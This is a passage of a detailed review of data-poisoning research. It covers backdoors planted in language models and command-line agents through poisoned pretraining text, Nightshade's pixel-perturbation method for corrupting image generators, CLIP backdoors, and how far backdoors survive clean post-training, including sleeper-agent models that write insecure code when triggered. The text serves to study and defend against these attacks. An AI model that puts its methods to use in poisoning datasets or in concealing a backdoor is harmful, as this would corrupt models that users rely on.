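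More recently, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied model size while holding both the number and the share of poisoned documents constant in pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The poisoning was meant to make a command-line agent run a harmful command, and an attack counted as successful if the agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, in order of model size. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues measured these rates after clean post-training, so the larger models may have retained the backdoor better without having learned it faster.

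### Clean data as contrast and as competition

In the studies described so far, clean data either diluted the poison slightly or made no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports that it can also make a backdoor stronger. The researchers told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction and for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name.

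Adding clean lists had reduced the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. Extra training time does not explain the result, since training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

A small regression model offers an explanation. Suppose that the tendency to answer in German is

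a × (the prompt asks for numbers) + b × (the prompt mentions Michael),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. In the poisoned lists both are always 1, so the data determine only the sum a + b. Training with a penalty on large weights assigns most of that sum to a, the number task. An ordinary question from Michael does not ask for numbers, so only b counts, and b is small. The clean lists show that asking for numbers does not go with German, which pushes a towards zero and forces b to account for the effect.

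Clarke and colleagues found similar results with old-fashioned bird names, with examples of cheating on tasks, and in an image classifier. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. In the bird-name experiment, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones gave Gemma-3-4b a nineteenth-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael, but with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, the figure was 7.7%. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning on narrow tasks. A web corpus already contains a great deal of ordinary text without the trigger, so a pretraining attacker probably wouldn't need to add clean examples to create this contrast. The finding does undermine tests that check whether suspicious data is harmful by training on it alone.

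The clearest evidence for the share, rather than the number, comes from an attack whose main version has no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short answers to everyday prompts while secretly favouring a target such as Catholicism, then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still named the target more often when asked for their favourites. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned answers while keeping their share at 40% did not make it more effective.

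Draganov and colleagues present this as contradicting the fixed-count result, but the two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the local share. Without a trigger, every clean answer also teaches the model how to respond to everyday prompts, so it directly counteracts the poison. But the comparison covers only a twofold difference in count, and the type of prompt also had a large effect. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the model named Catholicism more than half the time when the answers were to open-ended prompts, and less than 20% of the time when they were to moderately open-ended ones.

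### False claims without a trigger

When an attacker wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everybody, the false documents compete with all the true text on the same subject. As with pictures of a common concept, the share of false documents among those on the subject should decide how often the model repeats the falsehood, so an attacker facing ten times as much true text would need ten times as many false documents.

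*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) tested slanted claims of this kind. The researchers wrote short texts giving various reasons to prefer one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. Then they checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to new sentences favouring the chosen company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

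The poison clearly shifted these preferences. Before any post-training, the shift was roughly the same across model sizes, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 5.2 million. If the absolute amount alone decided the outcome, this 20-fold increase should have produced a stronger effect in the larger models. The result therefore suggests that the share matters more than the count, although the researchers did not test a fixed count across model sizes, and larger models might resist such claims for some other reason.

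In a simulated attack published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The resulting models could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, reports that the attacks targeted selected medical topics and that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The poisoned models still performed well on tests, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported, so a good score doesn't show that a model's medical advice is safe.

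A poisoning rate of 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, and the share within a single topic can be much higher. If one token in 10,000 concerns a particular vaccine, added misinformation about it equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make up about 9% of the text on that vaccine. For a topic with a tenth as much coverage, it would make up half. Rarely discussed treatments are therefore more exposed than common ones, and a general medical examination may contain few questions about them.

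The rate is also about six times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, it would amount to 2.6 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 backdoor documents.

### How far the fixed count extends

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. They tried only three counts, so judging by success and failure alone, the number needed could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest, or roughly with the 0.3 power of corpus size. There is evidence against such a rise, because the larger models needed fewer poisoned documents before the backdoor appeared. Even at that rate, a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the largest one tested,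 would require only about 1,000 poisoned documents.

This extrapolation assumes that much larger models learn in the same way, and it covers only attacks that make a model produce gibberish. Anthropic's summary calls it an open question whether the result holds for larger models and more complex behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the experiment did not involve stealing data or gaining access to an agent's memory, and that its largest model was far smaller than today's leading models, many of which also have a different architecture. The result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents would be enough for one.

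The experiments of Hu and colleagues suggest that harder behaviours do require more poisoned documents. In a single run with their 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents with a rare-string trigger led the agent to issue the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. That is ten times the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish, in a corpus less than half the size of the largest in the gibberish study. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as their number. With the ordinary-text trigger and the same poisoning rate of 0.1%, one way of writing the documents led to 92.7% success and another to 3.2%.

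## Image generators: corrupting one concept with about a hundred pictures

The best-known claim about protected images is that around a hundred of them can make a large image generator draw the wrong thing for a common word, despite all the unaltered training pictures labeled with that word. The claim comes from research on Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago first described in October 2023.

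### How few pictures go with one word

Shan and colleagues first counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of 600 million captioned web pictures that developers have used to train Stable Diffusion and similar generators. They treated each noun as a concept and found that over 92% of concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions, or 240,000 pictures. They call this concept sparsity. Including captions with closely related words raises the limit to only 0.2%, or 1.2 million pictures.

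Someone who wants to corrupt a concept therefore competes with the thousands or hundreds of thousands of pictures of that concept, not all 600 million. But this sparsity alone doesn't make a hundred pictures enough. A hundred altered pictures among 240,000 clean ones make up only 0.04% of the total, so for the attack to work, each must affect the model far more than a clean one does.

### How Nightshade alters a picture

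The crude way to make an image generator draw cats when asked for dogs is to train it on pictures of cats captioned "dog". Shan and colleagues found that this works but takes several hundred to a thousand pictures per concept, and anyone who compares such a picture with its caption will notice the mismatch. Nightshade instead starts with real pictures of dogs that have accurate captions and changes only the pixels.

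To find suitable captions, the attacker first ranks those in an ordinary collection by their closeness to "dog", using a text encoder, a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The attacker then picks at random from the captions near the top and takes the pictures that go with them. "A brown dog on a lawn" would qualify, but an advertisement for a hotel with a pool, a garden and dog-friendly rooms would not, because training on it would mostly change what the model associates with other words.

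Next, the attacker asks an existing generator for "a photo of a cat" to obtain a set of anchor images. The software pairs each dog picture x with an anchor xₐ and searches for a small change δ to the pixels that solves

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖², with the visible difference between x + δ and x kept below p.

F is a feature extractor, which converts a picture into the numbers a generator works with. The squared term is the distance between the altered dog and the cat in this feature space. The visible difference is the LPIPS score, which approximates how different two pictures look to people, and p is the highest score allowed.

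The method works because generators such as Stable Diffusion do not train directly on pixels. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that an encoder first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the diffusion network trains on these. A person who checks an altered picture sees a dog and a caption about a dog, but the network receives numbers close to those for a picture of a cat. Developers rarely change the encoder when they update a generator, and all the Stable Diffusion 1.x models share one.

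Nightshade also needs few pictures because their effects on the model's weights add up. Its captions all centre on one word, and its generated anchors resemble each other more than photographs from the web do, so the altered pictures adjust the weights in similar directions. Unaltered photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting and background, and their captions mention other things too, so their adjustments point in many directions and partly cancel out.

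### Success with 50, 100 and 200 pictures

Shan and colleagues tested the method on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures from the Conceptual Captions dataset. They downloaded three already trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 pictures. They attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects such as "boat" and 30 art styles such as "cubism") and chose the replacement for each at random from the same category.

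With 50 altered pictures, the attack success rate was around 70 to 80%, and with 200 it exceeded 84% on all four generators. On SDXL, the rate measured by the classifier was 85% with 100 pictures and 96% with 200. These figures leave out some of the damage, because a poisoned generator sometimes still drew a recognisable dog, but one that could have six legs. Of the images that showed the right concept, human raters found only 40% usable when the generator had trained on 25 altered pictures, and 20% when it had trained on 50.

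An artist who alters pictures can't know which generator will train on them, so Shan and colleagues also computed the alterations with one generator's feature extractor and trained a different generator on the altered pictures. With 200 altered pictures, the success rate fell but stayed above 72%.

### Spread to related concepts

The damage spreads to concepts related to the one the attacker chose. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", prompts for a dragon or for a painting by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan also went wrong, although no altered picture had a caption about either. To measure the spread on SDXL, they grouped other concepts by how far their text encodings were from that of the poisoned concept. Synonyms are typically less than about 4.8 apart by this measure.

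| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group (average) | Success with 100 pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The figures in the last row are within the range of errors the classifier makes on an unpoisoned generator. In the other rows, more poisoned pictures spread the corruption further, and 300 corrupt more than half the output for only loosely related concepts. The corruption spreads because text encoders give related words similar encodings. "Dog" and "puppy" have nearly the same encoding, so the network can hardly learn a wrong picture for one without changing its output for the other.

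Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, found the same effect in a separate project. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes poisoning that makes a generator produce unsafe images in response to harmless prompts. The poisoning also affected prompts that the attackers had not targeted, which made the attack easier to notice. The researchers identified conceptual similarity as an important cause. An artist who wants to deter scraping may welcome this leakage, but it also means that someone who corrupts one style cannot confine the damage to it.

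### When a whole generator collapses

Poisoning many concepts at once has a stronger effect. When Shan and colleagues gave SDXL 100 altered pictures for each of 250 concepts, it began to fail on prompts in general. On a measure of how well images match their prompts, the clean model scored 0.33 and random noise scored 0.20. The poisoned model scored 0.24, below the 0.26 of AttnGAN, a generator from 2017. With 500 poisoned concepts, the score fell to 0.21.

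This result took 25,000 altered pictures, 100 for each of 250 concepts. That is a quarter of an update of 100,000 pictures, or half if the update was 50,000, the size given in an appendix to the paper. A developer would have to add an update in which at least one picture in four was altered, although people sometimes cite the result as though a tiny share of poison had destroyed a model.

Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, repeated the experiment with fewer poisoned pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pictures, including only 40 poisoned ones for each targeted concept, and then asked it for images of 1,000 common concepts. The table gives the percentage of images that matched the prompt when the poisoned pictures were simply mislabelled and when they were altered with Nightshade's published code.

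| Concepts poisoned | Poisoning rate | Mislabelled pictures | Nightshade pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 65% | 73% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 57% |

The model declines gradually as more concepts are poisoned, and it takes more concepts to do the same damage with Nightshade pictures than with mislabelled pictures. The damage extends beyond the attacked concepts, since concepts with no altered pictures suffered about as much as the others. In the run with 100 Nightshade concepts they did worse, with 72% of images matching the prompt, compared with 81% for the poisoned concepts.

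Ding and colleagues attribute the collapse to the part of the network that links words to regions of a picture. They model training as matching a map of meanings to a map of pictures, using captioned examples as guides. Random wrong pairs make the matching harder. They prove, for a simplified case in which clean concepts are well separated, that poisoning can be arranged so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. Their further claim that a network unable to learn such a tangled match falls back on meaningless averages is a conjecture, although the scattered noise they found inside the failing models fits it. Their theory gives no threshold for the collapse. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) nevertheless treats the effect as established, and starts from the problem of how an attacker can put many working backdoors in one generator without causing the collapse.

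### What "a hundred pictures" means

The three large generators in Shan and colleagues' experiment had finished their main training before they were trained on any altered pictures. A hundred altered pictures made up 0.1% of the 100,000 used in the later update. The original training set, with hundreds of millions of pictures, affected the update only through what the models had already learned from it.

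Their model trained from scratch gives a better idea of how poison competes with clean data. When the researchers added more clean pictures of a concept, the number of altered ones needed for a success rate above 90% grew linearly, at about 2% of the clean number. For the 2,260 clean pictures of an average targeted concept, that is

0.02 × 2,260 ≈ 45.

The result is still remarkable, because 45 pictures among 2,305 are a local share of only 2%. A generator that reproduced this mix would go wrong one time in fifty. For it to go wrong 90% of the time, each altered picture would have to count as much as about 450 clean ones.

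The amount of poison needed grows linearly with the number of clean pictures, which suggests that clean pictures of a dog each tend to push the model slightly towards the right answer, and that these pushes add up. If the adjustments from clean pictures pointed in purely random directions, their sum would grow only with the square root of their number, and four times as many clean pictures would need twice as much poison rather than four times as much.

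The large generators had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2% rule held at that scale, someone who wanted to corrupt such a concept in a model trained from scratch would need

0.02 × 986,000 ≈ 20,000

altered pictures, or 200 times the number in the headline. Among 600 million pictures they would still be a poisoning rate of only 0.003%. The extrapolation covers a factor of more than 400, and nobody has trained a generator of that size to check it. For rarer concepts the number is much lower. One with 10,000 clean pictures would need about 200 altered ones.

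The update experiments fit the rule less well. If the 100,000 new pictures had the same mix as the original 600 million, about 160 of them would have concerned a typical targeted concept, and under the 2% rule about three altered pictures would have been enough to corrupt it. A hundred would have made up nearly 40% of the new pictures of that concept. A trained generator thus seems to resist poison better than it would if only the clean pictures in the update counted, presumably because it has already learned the concept, but far less well than if all 986,000 earlier pictures of the concept still counted in full.

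The same hundred pictures could corrupt a concept if a company adds a modest batch of new data to an old model, but have almost no effect if it trains a new model on everything it has collected. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows. That result does not apply to a concept such as "dog", because a larger scrape of the web brings in more ordinary pictures of dogs but no more examples of a string that only the attacker uses.

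### Earlier evidence from models that match pictures with text

The constant number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger had already appeared in image models two years before Nightshade. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and training makes their outputs more similar for a picture and its own caption and less similar for other pairs. CLIP doesn't generate images, but image generators use its text encoder, and researchers use CLIP to judge what a generated image shows.

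Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on three million captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions. In one attack, they tried to make the models give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label by adding copies of the picture with captions about that label. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three copies, or 0.0001% of the dataset. The picture was unique, so no clean example contradicted the false captions. In a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 copies.

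The backdoor's trigger was a small checkerboard patch, meant to make the model treat any picture carrying it as the attacker's chosen class. With 300 patched pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded half the time. When the researchers kept the number at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to three million pictures, the backdoor's strength, measured by how similar the model's outputs for different patched pictures became, hardly changed. With 75 patched pictures, the backdoor kept its strength in training sets of up to a million pictures but weakened at two and three million.

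This is a sixtyfold range in clean data, wider than the range in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. However, the models passed through the data 30 times, so each patched picture had 30 chances to take effect. The drop at 75 also shows that a count just above the threshold in a small dataset may fall below it in a larger one.

Later work tested the same attacks on larger datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports a test on LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million pictures, in which the attackers could replace pictures but not write captions. Altering 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, changed the model's label for the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoors succeed almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but are easy to detect.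 The paper also reports an unintentional backdoor in the Conceptual Captions dataset, which a popular public model had learned.

### Newer generators and other research groups

Nightshade's four test models date from 2023 or earlier, and training practice has changed since. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues surveyed 13 generators. Among those released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, all the generators whose developers disclosed the source of their captions relied on a vision-language model, software that writes descriptions of pictures, instead of the text found on the web page.

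Such a captioner defeats plain mislabelling because it writes "cat" under a picture of a cat, whatever the web page called it. A Nightshade picture of a dog gets past the captioner, which still recognises a dog. But Wu and colleagues expect pictures altered for one generator to have little effect on others, because the alteration depends on the feature space of the model being trained. That is hard to reconcile with the 72% that Shan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, measured across models. The older figure is a measurement rather than an expectation, but it covers only four early generators. How well Nightshade's alterations transfer to generators with newer encoders remains open.

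Wu and colleagues instead altered pictures so that the captioner would misdescribe them, for example by describing a statue as a cat. The generator then trains on a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pictures while poisoning 25 concepts at once. Without poison, the generator failed on 9% of prompts. It failed on 58% with 25 altered pictures per concept, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125. With 125, the failure rate was 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX, a 2024 model with a newer architecture.

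By these figures, newer designs are no harder to corrupt, but a quarter of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, with 125 altered pictures for each of 25 concepts. The researchers drew their targets from the 100 most common concepts and assigned each picture to one concept, so the 9,375 clean pictures averaged at most about 94 per concept. For a typical target, altered pictures therefore outnumbered clean ones. In a single run, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, including 500 altered ones per concept, and failed on 97% of prompts.

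Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to an independent test of Nightshade in *The Alignment Illusion*, as a comparison for their own attack on a later training stage. They fine-tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 2% poison and counted how often a prompt with a common word produced an unrequested feature. Strawberries appeared in 91% of SDXL's images for "fruit" prompts, up from 9% before poisoning, and in 94% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, up from 6%. The rate of bald chief executives rose from 5% to 75% on SDXL and from 9% to 67% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The weakest result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 52%, for cats in anime style.

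Duan and colleagues confirm that the technique works when another research group uses it, and on a generator from late 2024. They did not replicate the original claim of "a hundred pictures", because their poisoning rate was 20 times the 0.1% in that claim, and adding a feature to an image is easier than replacing a dog with a cat.

All these researchers poisoned their own copies of publicly downloadable models, so none of the experiments shows damage to a commercial image service. In the closest test, Wu and colleagues submitted altered pictures to commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google, which miscaptioned 42% and 45% of them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then failed on 82% of prompts when fine-tuned on the pictures that had fooled Microsoft's service, and on 73% when fine-tuned on those that had fooled Google's. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. To show that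 Nightshade had harmed a commercial generator, someone would have to establish that altered pictures entered its training set and compare it with a version trained without them. Outsiders normally have access to neither the data nor the second model.

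## Whether the effect survives later training

Most of the success rates so far describe a model soon after it trained on altered items, but developers usually do more training after that. An effect can last in three senses. It can remain while the same model trains on more clean data of the same kind, it can remain through the post-training that language models go through, or it can reappear in a successor that developers later train from scratch. A successor starts from random weights, so the effect reappears only if the new training set includes the altered items or something derived from them.

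### More clean data

The 250-document experiment is a poor test of persistence. The researchers scattered the poisoned documents over the whole run, so the 13-billion-parameter model had yet to see more than 100 of them when it first produced gibberish, and these renewed the backdoor until training ended. To test the effect of clean text alone, Souly and colleagues used the copies of Pythia that switched from English to German in response to a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining without poison for at least 1,700 batches.

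The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds, in the three models that Souly and colleagues followed. All three had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but from different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. In one model, the rate fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. The researchers draw no conclusion about which mixtures make the backdoor last longest, which seems right with only three models.

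In another test, they gave a copy five batches of pure poison about 1,000 batches before the end of Pythia's schedule and let it finish on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each tenfold increase removed about the same number of percentage points. For example, a backdoor that loses 10 points between the 10th and the 100th clean batch would lose about 10 more by the 1,000th. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too, but the clean text soon stopped this. Poisoning early in training therefore has an advantage for the attacker, because the backdoor that remains is harder to detect.

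Slow decay fits the local-share argument, since text without the trigger can weaken the backdoor only by moving weights that both kinds of text use. But these tests were short. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 batches come to

1,700 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 3.6 billion tokens,

or about 1.2% of Pythia's full training. A model poisoned at the halfway point would normally have another 72,000 batches ahead of it. The copy poisoned near the end also trained at the lowest learning rate in the schedule, when each batch changes the weights least.

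Souly and colleagues almost completely removed a backdoor by fine-tuning the model further on clean data. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then trained it only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come first. When the researchers instead shuffled the poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, the clean data made almost no difference. In a shuffled dataset, later poisoned examples can restore what the clean ones undo.

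The Nightshade team reported a more durable effect in an image generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 500 altered pictures of a concept and then updated it with randomly chosen clean pictures. After 200,000 of these, the attack success rate was still 84%. However, if the clean pictures had the same mix as the original training data, only about 330 of them showed the concept, fewer than the 500 altered ones. The result suggests that a developer's routine updates would take a long time to repair a corrupted concept. It does not show how quickly a developer who noticed the fault could repair it with, say, 20,000 clean pictures of that concept.

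### From sleeper agents to poisoned pretraining

In post-training, unlike further pretraining, developers choose the data to change how the model behaves. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this also removes backdoors. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, for example by writing code with security holes, and then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors often survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective at removing them, especially in smaller models.

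Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that the attack in the sleeper-agents study took place entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Someone who can only post pages on the web can't add data at that stage. The study showed that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it did not show that poisoned web text could create one that lasts.

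To test whether the effect of poisoning survives later training, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They placed poisoned documents at random positions in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and then gave every model clean post-training in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They used the chat formats of five other models because an attacker would not know which format the developer would use.

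The researchers tried four attacks separately, each with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | Yes | More leakage than from a hand-written extraction request in models above 1 billion parameters |
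| Complying with harmful requests (jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or one false answer, over another | No | A consistent bias towards the planted choice |

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, computed with a separate language model, exceeded 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so an ordinary quality check would not reveal the attack. For the prompt-repeating attack, the researchers measured how much of the prompt appeared in the answer and took the best of ten attempts. Larger models leaked more of the prompt.

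The biased comparisons had no trigger, so they could affect any user. The researchers planted 50 preferences between competing products and 50 factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. They tested each with questions worded differently from those in the poison, and compared the model's probabilities for the planted answer and its opposite. This test can detect a shift towards the planted answer even when the model still gives the right one most of the time.

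The jailbreak's failure is the main difference from the sleeper agents, but the trigger still had some effect. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the model often gave a rambling, incoherent answer instead of a refusal or useful instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complex pattern, since they were trained on 100 billion tokens, only about 5% of the full training run for that design. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. So we can't tell from the experiment whether safety training removed the backdoor or the model never properly learned it.

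They then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four. A rate of 0.01% (10 million poisoned tokens) worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear after post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens). At the lowest rate, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens), the attack did not clearly persist. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in the later experiment contained 420,000 tokens, which is between the last two amounts, so it is uncertain whether a backdoor planted with so few documents would survive this kind of post-training.

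Souly and colleagues did not post-train those gibberish models, but they tried a small-scale version of post-training on models with the language-switch backdoor. They treated a German answer as a stand-in for a harmful one and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow general instructions. The examples targeted the planted behaviour much more directly than most real post-training would, because the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to remove.

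### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues added a further stage, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, after putting their poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. All three stages used clean data. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the 4-billion-parameter agent, pretrained with 0.1% poison, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

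| After this stage | Trigger made of ordinary text | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate rises during clean fine-tuning because the test uses a chat format that the model has not yet learned when pretraining ends. Once fine-tuning teaches the model to respond in that format, the test can detect the backdoor. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once fine-tuning has made the model useful.

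The DPO and reinforcement learning that followed had little effect on the backdoor, but both were brief. The settings Hu and colleagues report imply about 220 steps of DPO, at one-fortieth of the fine-tuning stage's peak learning rate. Reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, which the agent went through ten times. Companies now train agents on far more tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a backdoor would survive a long reinforcement learning run.

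The figures for 32 attempts are relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. On a single attempt, the agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Most of the successes must therefore have come from a minority of prompts, so after many failures, trying a different request is more useful to an attacker than repeating the same one.

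Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the rare string, with one run at each rate. The run they used for comparison, at 0.1%, ended with a success rate of 20.0%. The rate was 0.8% with 0.01% poison and 1.4% with 0.0005%. With about 1,000 test prompts, the last two results are roughly 8 and 14 successes, and the researchers attribute the higher result with less poison to chance. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived even at the lowest poisoning rate, though its average strength is much less certain.

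### Do larger models keep more of it?

Hu and colleagues suggest that their success rates rose with model size because larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the opposite trend for planted preferences between companies. The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Each shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model chose the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

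| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The pattern is similar at lower poisoning rates. At 0.01%, the share of the effect that survives later training falls from 58% in the smallest model to 18% in the largest.

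These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. The preference study compares the effect before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues give only success rates at each stage, and the rate after pretraining is too low to serve as a baseline because the pretrained model doesn't know the chat format. The earliest usable baseline is the rate after supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the smallest, middle and largest agents kept 92%, 93% and 101% of that rate with the ordinary-text trigger, and 68%, 59% and 80% with the rare string. The share kept rises only slightly with size for the ordinary-text trigger and doesn't rise steadily for the rare string. The larger agents already had their advantage after supervised fine-tuning, so they may have learned the backdoor better in pretraining, kept more of it during supervised fine-tuning,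 or both.

Results also varied widely between runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents finished with success rates between 24.4% and 83.5%. The overall rise with model size is still convincing for that trigger, because the smallest agents ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% and the largest from 87.9% to 96.7%. With the rare string, the gap between the two ranges was only 0.2 percentage points, from 3.6% for the best of the smallest agents to 3.8% for the worst of the largest.

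Some of the apparent loss of preference could come from a change in test format, because the researchers tested each pretrained model in the format of its poisoned text and each fine-tuned model in its chat format. The preference could still be present but harder to bring out. They also had only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so the difference between 4% and 14% in the two largest models may be due to chance. The decline from 40% is too large and too regular to dismiss as chance.

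In a third study, Zhang and colleagues planted both kinds of behaviour in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models leaked prompts more, but they saw no other clear relationship with size. The biased comparisons they planted survived post-training, so the decline in the preference study probably does not continue to zero in every larger model. The decline may depend on the fine-tuning data, which differed between the studies.

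### How much text the models had seen

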